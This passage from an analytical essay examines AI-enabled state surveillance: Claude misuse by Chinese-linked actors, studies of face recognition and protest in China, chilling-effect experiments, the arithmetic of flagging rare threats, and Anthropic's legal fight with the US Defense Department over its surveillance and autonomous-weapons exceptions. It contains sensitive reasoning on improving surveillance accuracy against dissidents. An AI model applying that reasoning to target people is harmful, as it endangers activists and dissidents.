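Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on China. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, people whom Anthropic suspects of working in line with the Chinese government used its Claude models to compile dossiers and daily reports. The targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan organisations and followers of the Falun Gong religious movement, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). People linked to China's police and state security also used Claude to target organisers of events commemorating the Tiananmen Square massacre.

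An intelligence office for religious affairs in China went from "many teams of analysts" to a single office with an AI assistant, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In Mali, one consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. Both cases support the cost calculation because they suggest that language models are already replacing surveillance staff. They are probably a small share of such uses, because Anthropic can detect misuse of its own models, but a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to show anyone what it is doing.

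The Chinese leadership seems to want more from AI than lower costs. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026) says the security bureaucracy remains fragmented even though Xi Jinping has centralised authority over it. It describes AI platforms as a workaround, meant to let the central leadership see more without reorganising the agencies, and says they may create new weaknesses. Hong Kong announced a similar project in September 2026, an "AI City Brain" that would analyse data from across the government in real time. A senior official said it was not for watching individuals, but the plan includes a police-led platform.

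Companies also advertise abilities that may not exist. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a police equipment exhibition in Beijing where firms claimed that their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A camera may be able to estimate a pulse, but a fast pulse could result from guilt, fear of the police or recent exercise.

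Democracies build such systems too. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six of them, including a Chinese policing platform, Russian and British systems, and a network of American cameras that read number plates. They found that systems in democracies and autocracies shared many of the features that help governments abuse them, such as police access to records collected for other purposes and users who ignored the rules on human oversight. They had expected these features to differ greatly. Because they chose six controversial systems, the comparison can't show how common such features are.

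### How far Ball's scenario goes beyond this

Ball imagines how an American government might combine these tools. Federal agents arrive in a city and residents start to organise against them. The government uses data it has bought to link residents' anonymous accounts to their real names. AI personas, which the FBI has been running for months, join private chat groups and pass on meeting places and times. By the time anyone reaches the street, face recognition systems are ready to identify particular people, and the police make mass arrests.

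Ball calls this scenario hypothetical, but says all the technology for it exists and is in widespread use. The data purchases, face recognition and number-plate cameras are real. Ball imagines the FBI's hundreds of AI personas and the combined system that tells the police whom to arrest as events unfold.

He concludes that only policy and budgets now prevent this. That is plausible for each tool by itself, but combining the tools would be harder. Agencies keep their records in different formats, guard them from one another and make mistakes when they merge them. If China's leaders still need a workaround for their divided bureaucracy, an American president would probably need one too.

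### Ten threats among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that any such system could reliably find a government's opponents. Software that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score should trigger action. Raising that threshold produces fewer false positives (innocent people or harmless acts flagged as threats) but misses more real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

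A person flagged by a surveillance system is less likely to be a real threat when real threats are rare. Suppose a government scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that correctly identifies 99% of threats and 99% of innocent people. On average, it catches 9.9 of the ten threats, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags is a real threat.

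Better AI could reduce false alarms by raising the system's accuracy above 99%. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would flag only about ten innocent people per million. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events," but this is mistaken as arithmetic because they hold the accuracy at 99%.

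A government could also run a second check on everyone the first one flagged. If the second check were just as accurate and made its errors independently, it would clear 99% of the 10,000 innocent people and leave about 100. A third check would leave about one. Each check would miss 1% of the real threats, so after all three the government would still catch an average of 9.7 of the ten.

But real errors are rarely independent. A lawyer who defends activists, or a novelist who writes about a revolution, might look suspicious to every system that reads their messages. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 innocent people are like this and no check ever clears them, while the errors about everyone else are independent.

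| Checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people, all errors independent | Innocent people, a tenth never cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

Because the checks share these errors, the third hardly helps and a fourth would add almost nothing. The government would still have cut its list from a million people to about 1,000, but 99% of the people left on it would be innocent.

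Human checks may not be independent either. An analyst who knows the software has flagged someone may assume the flag is justified. Just Security adds that analysts may expect more blame for ignoring a real threat than for acting on a false one, so they have a motive to approve whatever the software suggests.

Lermen and colleagues' work shows that extra checks can help a great deal with finding the account that belongs to a known person. They estimated that even if only one in 10,000 accounts had a match, their method could find 9% of the matches while keeping 90% of its answers correct. But they tested it on only about 5,000 accounts without a match, and the estimate relies on there having been no false matches among them. A single one would have pushed the share of correct answers far below 90%. If the true rate were one false match in 5,000, a test of that size could easily produce none,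 but a search of a million accounts would find 9 of the 100 real matches and about 200 false ones. That is much worse than 90% correct, but an investigator could still check about 209 cases by hand.

Predicting who will become a threat is much harder than matching accounts. An investigator can often confirm that two accounts belong to the same person, but can't confirm that someone will organise a protest next year. With ten real threats in a million people, a system also has very few examples to learn from. As Venkatasubramanian points out, such a prediction only places someone in a group whose members behave in a certain way on average. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the state already has a suspect. Their argument is strongest against systems that search a whole population for possible threats among people with no record of dissent.

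They also say such systems might become less accurate over time, partly because people adapt once they know what the authorities are looking for. People invent new slang, wear masks, leave their phones at home or talk face to face. A language model can probably recognise new slang sooner than a list of banned words could, but it can't analyse a conversation that nobody recorded. These precautions also make it harder for people to organise, so a government may benefit even when the precautions work.

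The other reason is that officials distort the data. Local officials may hide incidents when their superiors demand stability, or exaggerate them when their superiors demand vigilance. AI could reduce this problem if the central government received footage and messages directly instead of local summaries, and Rinaldi and Mei's account suggests that China's leaders hope for something like that. But local officials would still decide whom to detain and what to write in the file, and a system trained on those files would learn their habits too. The officials in Henan didn't need false data, because they could change people's codes directly.

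How much false positives harm a government depends on what it does to the people it flags. If it arrests 10,000 innocent people, their families and colleagues will know that obedience didn't protect them, and some may turn against the government. If it only reads more of their messages, most of them will never find out. Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of a backlash is China's covid policy, which the government abruptly relaxed in December 2022 after protests in many cities. The health codes had wrongly confined many people to their homes, but the lockdowns also confined millions whom nobody had misclassified. The protests are therefore weak evidence that people would rebel against errors in a quieter search for a few organisers.

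## What surveillance does to protest and speech

Surveillance can reduce protest even if it rarely finds the right people. The woman in the earlier example may stay home from the demonstration against the pipeline because she expects a camera to film her, even if the camera is broken. This is a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful speech or action because they think someone may be watching. If she goes, the police may identify her from the footage and question her a month later, which could also frighten her friends. Or they may read the organisers' messages and detain them the night before, so that the demonstration never happens. Stopping dissent before it appears in public is called preventive repression.

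A government can produce a chilling effect just by boasting about its cameras, because the effect depends on whether people believe they are being watched. It can punish protesters afterwards only if it has records of who was there, and it can prevent a protest only if it recognises the plan in time. When protests become rarer, it is often hard to tell whether the chilling effect, punishment or prevention is responsible.

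### How much people hold back

Kazakhstan is a good place to look for chilling effects. In January 2022 the state put down mass protests, leaving more than 200 people dead. Kazakhs must register their SIM cards with an identity document, and in 2019 the government briefly made them install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reported an experiment with 5,025 people there. Karpa randomly assigned them to read a reminder that the government could access their online activity, a statement that encryption kept their answers confidential, or only standard instructions. Karpa then asked everyone whether three things were justified: joining protests for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Karpa counted the answer "prefer not to answer" as self-censorship.

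Depending on the question, 29% to 32% of the people who read the standard instructions declined to answer. Reminding people of surveillance raised refusals by an average of 3.3 percentage points, mostly because of the question about protest. The reminder had no effect on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week, so it did not simply put people off the survey.

The reminder affected almost only people who followed foreign media. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.9 points for everyone else. Without a reminder, people who follow foreign media are usually more willing to answer such questions. Karpa thinks the reminder affected them more because they know better which opinions are dangerous. He also acknowledges that everyone else may already have been refusing so often that the reminder could hardly increase their refusals. If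 his first explanation is right, surveillance silences the people who could tell others something new. The students in the Beijing experiment who read foreign news were already telling their classmates little of it.

The promise of encryption made no detectable difference, but Karpa goes too far in concluding that privacy technology is no solution to growing surveillance. Kazakhs had reason to doubt the promise because, as he notes in *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, their government had intercepted encrypted traffic before. The researchers also paid people through their phone numbers, which are tied to their identity documents. The result shows that a sentence about encryption does not reassure people in this position, but it is weak evidence about people who use an encrypted app and trust it.

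The 3.3-point increase is only what a reminder added. Kazakhs already knew that their government watched them, and some of those who refused without a reminder were probably afraid too, so the full effect of surveillance is probably larger. But people lose nothing by skipping a survey question, and they may be less willing to give up a protest they care about.

Even a small effect could matter, because people's decisions to protest depend on one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join if one person has started, another if two have, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, nobody follows the first. A reminder of surveillance that silences one person in 30 could therefore stop a protest or make no difference, depending on whom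 it silences.

Chilling effects also occur in democracies. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent news articles to 827 people in Switzerland on 19 occasions over six weeks. Each time, participants were randomly assigned an article that either did or did not mention the collection of personal data. For example, one version was about a new abortion ban in some American states, and the other was about women deleting period-tracking apps in case someone used the data against them. After reading about data collection, people felt less comfortable sharing their opinions online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less comfortable searching for information on the subject. People who received more of these articles were not reliably more cautious than other participants, so the effect may have been brief.

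The Swiss experiment mostly measured how people said they felt, but other studies measured what people did. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the US National Security Agency's surveillance in 2013, people read fewer Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects and made fewer Google searches for sensitive terms, according to two studies that Festic and colleagues review. But fear does not always silence people. In a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the national security law of 2020, opponents of the government feared the law more. They responded by protecting their privacy more carefully and became more politically active on Facebook.

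### When people object to being watched

A government that advertises its surveillance may frighten people, but it may also make them angry. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) asked 2,133 Chinese internet users how much they supported four kinds of surveillance, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Everyone first read that surveillance helped catch criminals and control the pandemic. Some also read that the state used it to collect information on citizens' daily lives, suppress dissent, or both. The examples of suppression came from Chinese state media and included officials turning the health codes of the Henan bank customers red.

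| Kind of surveillance | Average support (out of 4) | Fall after reading about both motives |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phones' locations | 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases | 2.2 | 12.6% |

People distinguished between street cameras and searches of their phones. They disliked surveillance used for repression more than general monitoring, perhaps because they were already used to being monitored. Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) found in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* that awareness of possible misuse also reduced support for digital government tools in Russia, Turkey, Germany, the United States and Estonia.

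"Resistance" in Chen and Zhan's title means disapproval in an anonymous survey, and participants did not have to act on it. Support for street cameras remained high even among those who had read about both motives. The participants were mostly young, so their views may differ from those of older or rural Chinese people. The results show that Chinese citizens do not accept every kind of surveillance, but not that they would protest against it.

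Chen and Zhan suggest that governments have a reason to hide what surveillance is for. But a system that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, so a government has to choose between keeping people's support and making them afraid. Some governments try to make people fear their technology more than its abilities warrant. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. They argue that the bluff could fail once people see the system make mistakes, because people who have watched an algorithm err become less willing to defer to it. However, the research on this effect is mainly about people deciding whether to take an algorithm's advice, with no police to fear. Someone who would lose her job if a camera caught her at a protest can still be deterred, even if the camera misses half the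 crowd.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence on whether AI reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines two sets of records. One is a database of events that software extracted from news reports, including 9,267 cases of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. The other contains nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with face recognition companies. The paper compares each prefecture (a level of local government below the province) with itself over time, while accounting for nationwide changes.

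When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the reported averages, about 18 more events in a quarter led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with the 1.7 that a typical prefecture signed. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

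Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, such as a factory closure that led workers to protest and also led to the appointment of a worried new police chief. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, because a thunderstorm can keep people from gathering but has no obvious connection with the police budget. An algorithm chose, from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, the ones that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The unrest that the weather predicted also led to purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

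Those larger figures depend partly on chance, because the method divides the data at random and the published estimates come from one such division. The researchers report in a footnote that when they repeated the analysis with 100 different divisions, the median estimate was 0.24. The weather method therefore supports the claim that unrest causes purchases, but a figure between 0.20 and 0.25 is probably a better estimate of the effect.

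It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the police buy more face recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like the cause. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it, and whether the rise was smaller where the police already had more face recognition. In a prefecture with an average amount of face recognition, an increase of one standard deviation in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more face recognition, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where the police had also bought many cameras, although cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

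This is better evidence than a comparison of quiet cities with restless ones, but its weakness is that the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. A police force that spent heavily on face recognition might also have recruited more informers, who might have kept the peace. The researchers tested some alternative explanations of this kind. Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the result reflects well-run local government in general. Allowing for police hiring also made almost no difference to the result.

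Prefectures with more face recognition had smaller surges of unrest when conditions favoured it, but in average weather the extra face recognition made almost no difference. Only about a quarter of the unrest events were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threat to boycott.

The study also relies on events that reached the news. If officials who bought face recognition also became better at keeping protests out of the news, they would appear to have prevented protests that they had only hidden. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

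The companies that won these contracts benefited too. Within two years of a first contract from the police in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one Chinese city can therefore help pay for technology that other governments buy. The researchers call a regime that both gains from AI and drives its development an "AI-tocracy", but they do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

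### Why cameras alone do so little

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a larger study presented in August 2026, also found that cameras do little without face recognition. The study used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-level images from 577,637 places in China, and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, some signs of extra protests between 200 and 400 metres away, and no effect beyond that. Protesters seem to have moved a short distance away. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests overall.

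Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. This does not prove that face recognition was the cause, since a city that buys it may spend more on every kind of policing. But if unrest leads the police to buy face recognition, as Beraja and colleagues found, one would expect more protests in the cities that have it, which makes the association harder to dismiss. Two studies using different records of protest reached much the same result, although neither shows whether face recognition works by helping the police catch organisers or by frightening everyone else.

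Human surveillance may prevent unrest in ways that cameras can't. China employs people to watch particular neighbourhoods, report incidents and calm residents who have complaints. These agents lose between two and five points in their performance reviews if they fail to settle complaints and prevent collective action, according to Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes*. It found that complaints were less likely to turn into unrest where there were more agents, but not where there were more cameras. An agent who knows that a family is angry about a demolished house can visit them and promise compensation before they protest.

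Beraja and colleagues studied contracts from before police could use language models. China is now trying to combine the agents' knowledge with AI. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes systems that several Chinese institutions have been developing since the start of 2025, which use the reports neighbourhood workers upload through an app. If these systems work, officials could spot a dispute spreading across a city from reports of hundreds of separate visits. There is no comparable evidence yet on whether the systems reduce protest.

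### Punishment after the protest

Police who can identify people from recordings no longer have to arrest them on the spot. They can let a demonstration finish, avoid pictures of officers dragging people away, and pursue the participants over the following months. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) describes this pattern in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia, where governments have not formally banned protest. In Turkey, legal and administrative pressure often comes well after a demonstration or an online post, so people who get home without being arrested can't be sure they are safe.

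Such delays affect some people more than others. After the imprisonment of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, students and young activists continued to protest, while journalists, academics and public employees increasingly withdrew or censored themselves. Çetinkaya and Lubrani argue that students without careers can take more risks because they have less to lose than, for example, civil servants with pensions. If they are right, surveillance could leave the number of protests unchanged while removing the people whose absence from work would hurt the government most. Their short comparison of three countries has no figures on who took part, so it can't show how large this shift is or how much of it surveillance caused.

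Protesters who take turns organising and avoid having a visible leader are harder to identify, but they may also achieve less. A government that wants to make a deal needs someone to negotiate with, and protesters who don't know one another's names may struggle to agree on demands.

### Stopping protests in advance

*Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes preventing a protest from suppressing it, which means using force or arrests after it has begun. It illustrates the difference with two events in Zimbabwe. In March 2011 the authorities learned that the opposition was planning a march, sent out riot police and arrested organisers, and the march never happened. In August 2018 soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election. The United States expressed concern about the 2011 arrests but imposed new sanctions over the 2018 shootings.

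In the model, the opposition decides whether to plan a protest in public, in secret or not at all. Planning in secret is harder but less likely to alert the government. The government looks for signs of a protest and decides whether to block it, for example by closing a square or cutting off communications. Blocking has a cost, such as lost business, so the government does it only when a protest seems likely enough.

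A simplified version shows why this makes protest harder to predict. Let *q* be the probability of a protest, judged from everything the government can see. Let *L* be the harm a protest would do to the government and *C* the cost of blocking it. Blocking is worthwhile when

*q* × *L* > *C*, or *q* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose a protest would do the government 10 units of harm and blocking it would do 2. The government then blocks every protest that seems more than 20% likely, so only protests that looked unlikely beforehand still take place. Now suppose AI lets the police detain three organisers instead of closing the whole city centre, and the harm from blocking falls to 0.5. The government now blocks every protest that seems more than 5% likely, so any protest that still happens will surprise almost everyone, including the government.

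A country with few protests may therefore have a contented population or a state that stops every protest it can foresee. Andirin and colleagues try to distinguish the two using security alerts that a risk management company sent its clients between 2010 and 2019. They treat a month as a sign of prevention if the alerts did not warn of any protest in advance. This measure would also count months when nobody wanted to protest, but it often indicated prevention in months when protests did take place. It also rose and fell with repression during states of emergency.

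The study found that sanctions tended to follow suppression but not prevention. This gives governments a reason to prefer prevention, and AI could strengthen that reason, because detaining a few organisers at home attracts less attention than putting riot police on the streets. The study also found that when the prices of a country's commodity exports rose, the government did more to prevent protest but no more to suppress it. This suggests that governments use some of their extra income to stop opposition early, which is relevant to the comparison with oil states. The study did not measure AI, so it can't show that cheaper surveillance has the same effect as more money.

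A ruler who can't identify opponents may have to provide broad benefits to keep everyone fairly satisfied. Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance lets authoritarian governments replace some of these benefits with repression of particular people, which is cheaper. The Gulf monarchs spent on welfare partly because they feared revolt, and a ruler in their position might spend less with this kind of surveillance.

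### Mass protests in China and Iran

In October 2022 someone hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacking the surveillance state and calling for resistance to a "dictator". The next month people in several Chinese cities protested against the covid lockdowns. Many held up blank sheets of white paper, and some also made political demands. The government did not prevent these White Paper protests, despite having one of the most extensive surveillance systems in the world. Some Chinese cameras can alert the police when a person unfurls a banner, according to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*, but it is not known whether the police used this feature in 2022.

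The protests fit Andirin and colleagues' argument that protests in a preventive state come as a surprise. Almost everyone in China had experienced the lockdowns, so people in different cities could become angry at the same time without an organiser. In Granovetter's example, a shared grievance would make each person willing to act with fewer others already on the street. The blank paper also gave censors no words to search for.

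Even perfect face recognition would have limited power over a very large crowd. Suppose the police can identify everyone at a protest but have only enough officers and courts to punish 1,000 of them. Each person's chance of punishment would be one in two in a crowd of 2,000, but one in 1,000 in a crowd of a million. People who expect a small crowd therefore have much more to fear, and surveillance is likely to be better at keeping protests small than at ending large ones. Penalties that software can impose without officers or courts, such as a red health code, would weaken the protection that a large crowd gives its members.

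Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the Chinese government relaxed its covid rules soon after the protests but also detained or pressured some participants. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition powers domestic operations for China's growing surveillance state* cites news reports that the authorities used face recognition to target participants. So surveillance didn't prevent the protests, but it then helped the state punish people for them. We don't know how many earlier protests it had prevented, or how many people it has since deterred from protesting.

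Iran's government installed AI cameras after the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking them. The cameras also did not stop millions of people from demonstrating across all 31 provinces in January 2026, in what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest protests since 1979. This is a weaker test than China's, because the cameras were meant to enforce a dress code, and a system built to find organisers might have done more. But it shows that people will protest in front of cameras if they are angry enough and expect enough others to join them.

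The Iranian state survived by killing people with live ammunition. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Cameras could help the state find protesters, but it still needed thousands of armed men who were willing to shoot them, and some of those men belonged to foreign militias.

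## The officials and AI companies whose cooperation control still needs

A government that knows who its opponents are still needs people to act against them. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The Stasi had informers throughout the city, and thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting, but the armed forces let the march pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Iran in January 2026, enough armed men obeyed the order to shoot protesters, and the government survived.

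Open refusal is dangerous, so officials who dislike an order usually try to obstruct it quietly. A policeman can knock softly and report that nobody was home. A clerk can warn the family before the policeman arrives, or copy the file for a journalist. Edward Snowden copied many files for journalists while he was a contractor for the National Security Agency.

The more people a secret programme needs, the more likely one of them is to expose it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, whatever the others do. If the programme needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody leaks that year is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. A ruler can improve these odds by using software to run the programme with 50 people, or by watching the staff so closely that each person's chance of leaking falls to 0.1%.

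| Chance that each person leaks | Nobody leaks, 1,000 people | Nobody leaks, 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 95% |

These figures are invented, and real people's decisions are not independent, because an order to fire on a crowd would shock many of them at once. One person can expose a secret by leaking it, but one policeman's refusal achieves little if a colleague takes his place, so refusals have to spread before they stop anything.

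### Monitoring the enforcers

According to Just Tech, besides neighbourhood agents, China employs "key population correction officers", who oversee former prisoners and people who have taken part in protests, and other staff who monitor migrant workers or check that residents comply with official ideology. Li (2023) argues in *The Human Level of China's Security State* that people remain at the centre of Xi Jinping's approach to social control and that technology is only meant to complement them.

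Much of this work is tedious, and some of it is risky. A grid worker, a kind of neighbourhood agent, may prefer to stay at home and falsely report that she visited an angry family. Her superiors used to have little chance of finding out. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone depends on another person's work but can't easily check it.

Chinese cities now use technology to check on their staff. Grid workers have to carry smartphones that track their movements, and they must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities also buy body cameras and AI platforms for supervising staff. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, calls the result a "two-layer panopticon" because one layer of surveillance covers the public and the other covers the state's own workers.

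Zhang and his team tested this idea with 51,611 government procurement contracts covering both kinds of surveillance. Protests became less common in cities that tracked their grid workers, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*. Zhang argues that each layer can reduce protest by itself and that the two may reinforce each other. He also thinks rulers have good reasons to like the second layer, because it is cheaper and easier to introduce than mass surveillance and the public objects to it less.

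The decrease was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the university's summary doesn't give its size. The cities also chose whether to track their workers. A city leader who insists on tracking may also press the police to detain more petitioners, or pay more compensation to families with complaints, and either could reduce protest. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that complaints were less likely to turn into unrest where there were more neighbourhood agents. If the agents' visits prevent unrest, ensuring that they make those visits should prevent more of it.

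A grid worker's phone can prove that she stood outside a flat, but not that she reported everything she heard inside, so she can still protect a neighbour by leaving something out. Warning the neighbour is harder, because a call or an unscheduled visit leaves a record. Tracking also has legitimate uses. Residents may want proof that officials are doing their jobs, and body camera footage can expose an officer who beats a suspect, provided that someone outside the police can see it.

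### Replacing the enforcers

A ruler who doesn't trust the police can also try to rely on fewer of them. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people after they bought face recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits had skilled desk jobs. The researchers treat this as a sign that the police were changing how they worked and had not bought AI just for show.

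The finding concerns new recruits, so it doesn't show that departments dismissed anyone or that the police became much smaller. It also dates from when the software could find people but not question or arrest them. At most, it shows the start of a shift from officers on the street to officers at screens.

Replacing patrolmen with analysts could make refusal less common, because an analyst who marks a face on a screen never has to meet the person and may never learn what happened to her. But an analyst may also see far more of the system than a patrolman does. A government that replaces a thousand patrolmen with fifty analysts will probably have fewer leaks, though each leak could reveal much more.

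AI already does some of the reading and sorting that clerks used to do, and officials can use a red health code to confine people without arresting them. Force is harder to automate. Amodei has argued that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, can't be relied on to show the critical judgement that professional soldiers exercise every day. He meant mainly that the weapons would make mistakes, but part of a soldier's judgement is knowing when to disobey. A government with reliable armed machines could have used them against the Leipzig protesters in 1989 without needing soldiers to obey.

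### Anthropic's two exceptions

As software takes over the work of clerks and soldiers, governments come to depend on the companies that supply it. Those companies can refuse to cooperate, as clerks and soldiers can. Anthropic tried to refuse in a dispute with the US Defense Department.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, though not of foreigners.

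In the autumn of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. It defended the weapons exception mainly by arguing that current models were too unreliable, and it offered to help improve them, so it might have dropped that exception later. Amodei defended the surveillance exception by arguing that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with the records that agencies buy, a problem that more reliable models would make worse.

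Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Department would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what the country needs for its defence. Amodei pointed out that the Department was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. He refused publicly on 26 February.

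The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed a formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, was still emailing Amodei about the wording of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

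Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government's measures while the case continued. In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

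Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She saw no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and noted that officials had kept discussing cooperation with the company on its newer Mythos model. She also set aside orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. But she left the Department free to choose another supplier.

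The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority decided that this required no bad motive. It said that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling. The majority also saw no retaliation, because in its view the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

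Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...* that a bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling threatened all defence contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, or the Supreme Court steps in, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

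### The case against letting companies set limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation reflects a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can limit what the military does, but the people affected by a company's terms of service did not elect its executives. Another company might also choose much worse restrictions than Anthropic did. An owner with investments in a foreign country could refuse to let the military spy on that country's government. A state that depends on one supplier has little power to bargain over such terms because it can't easily switch to another.

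The Department also worried that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Michael warned of this in a memo, citing an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

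Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Department has it, and the government did not dispute this in the California case. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the military can't keep using an old model forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. This is a fair point, since a supplier can influence next year's model without being able to shut down the current one, but it applies equally to OpenAI and Google.

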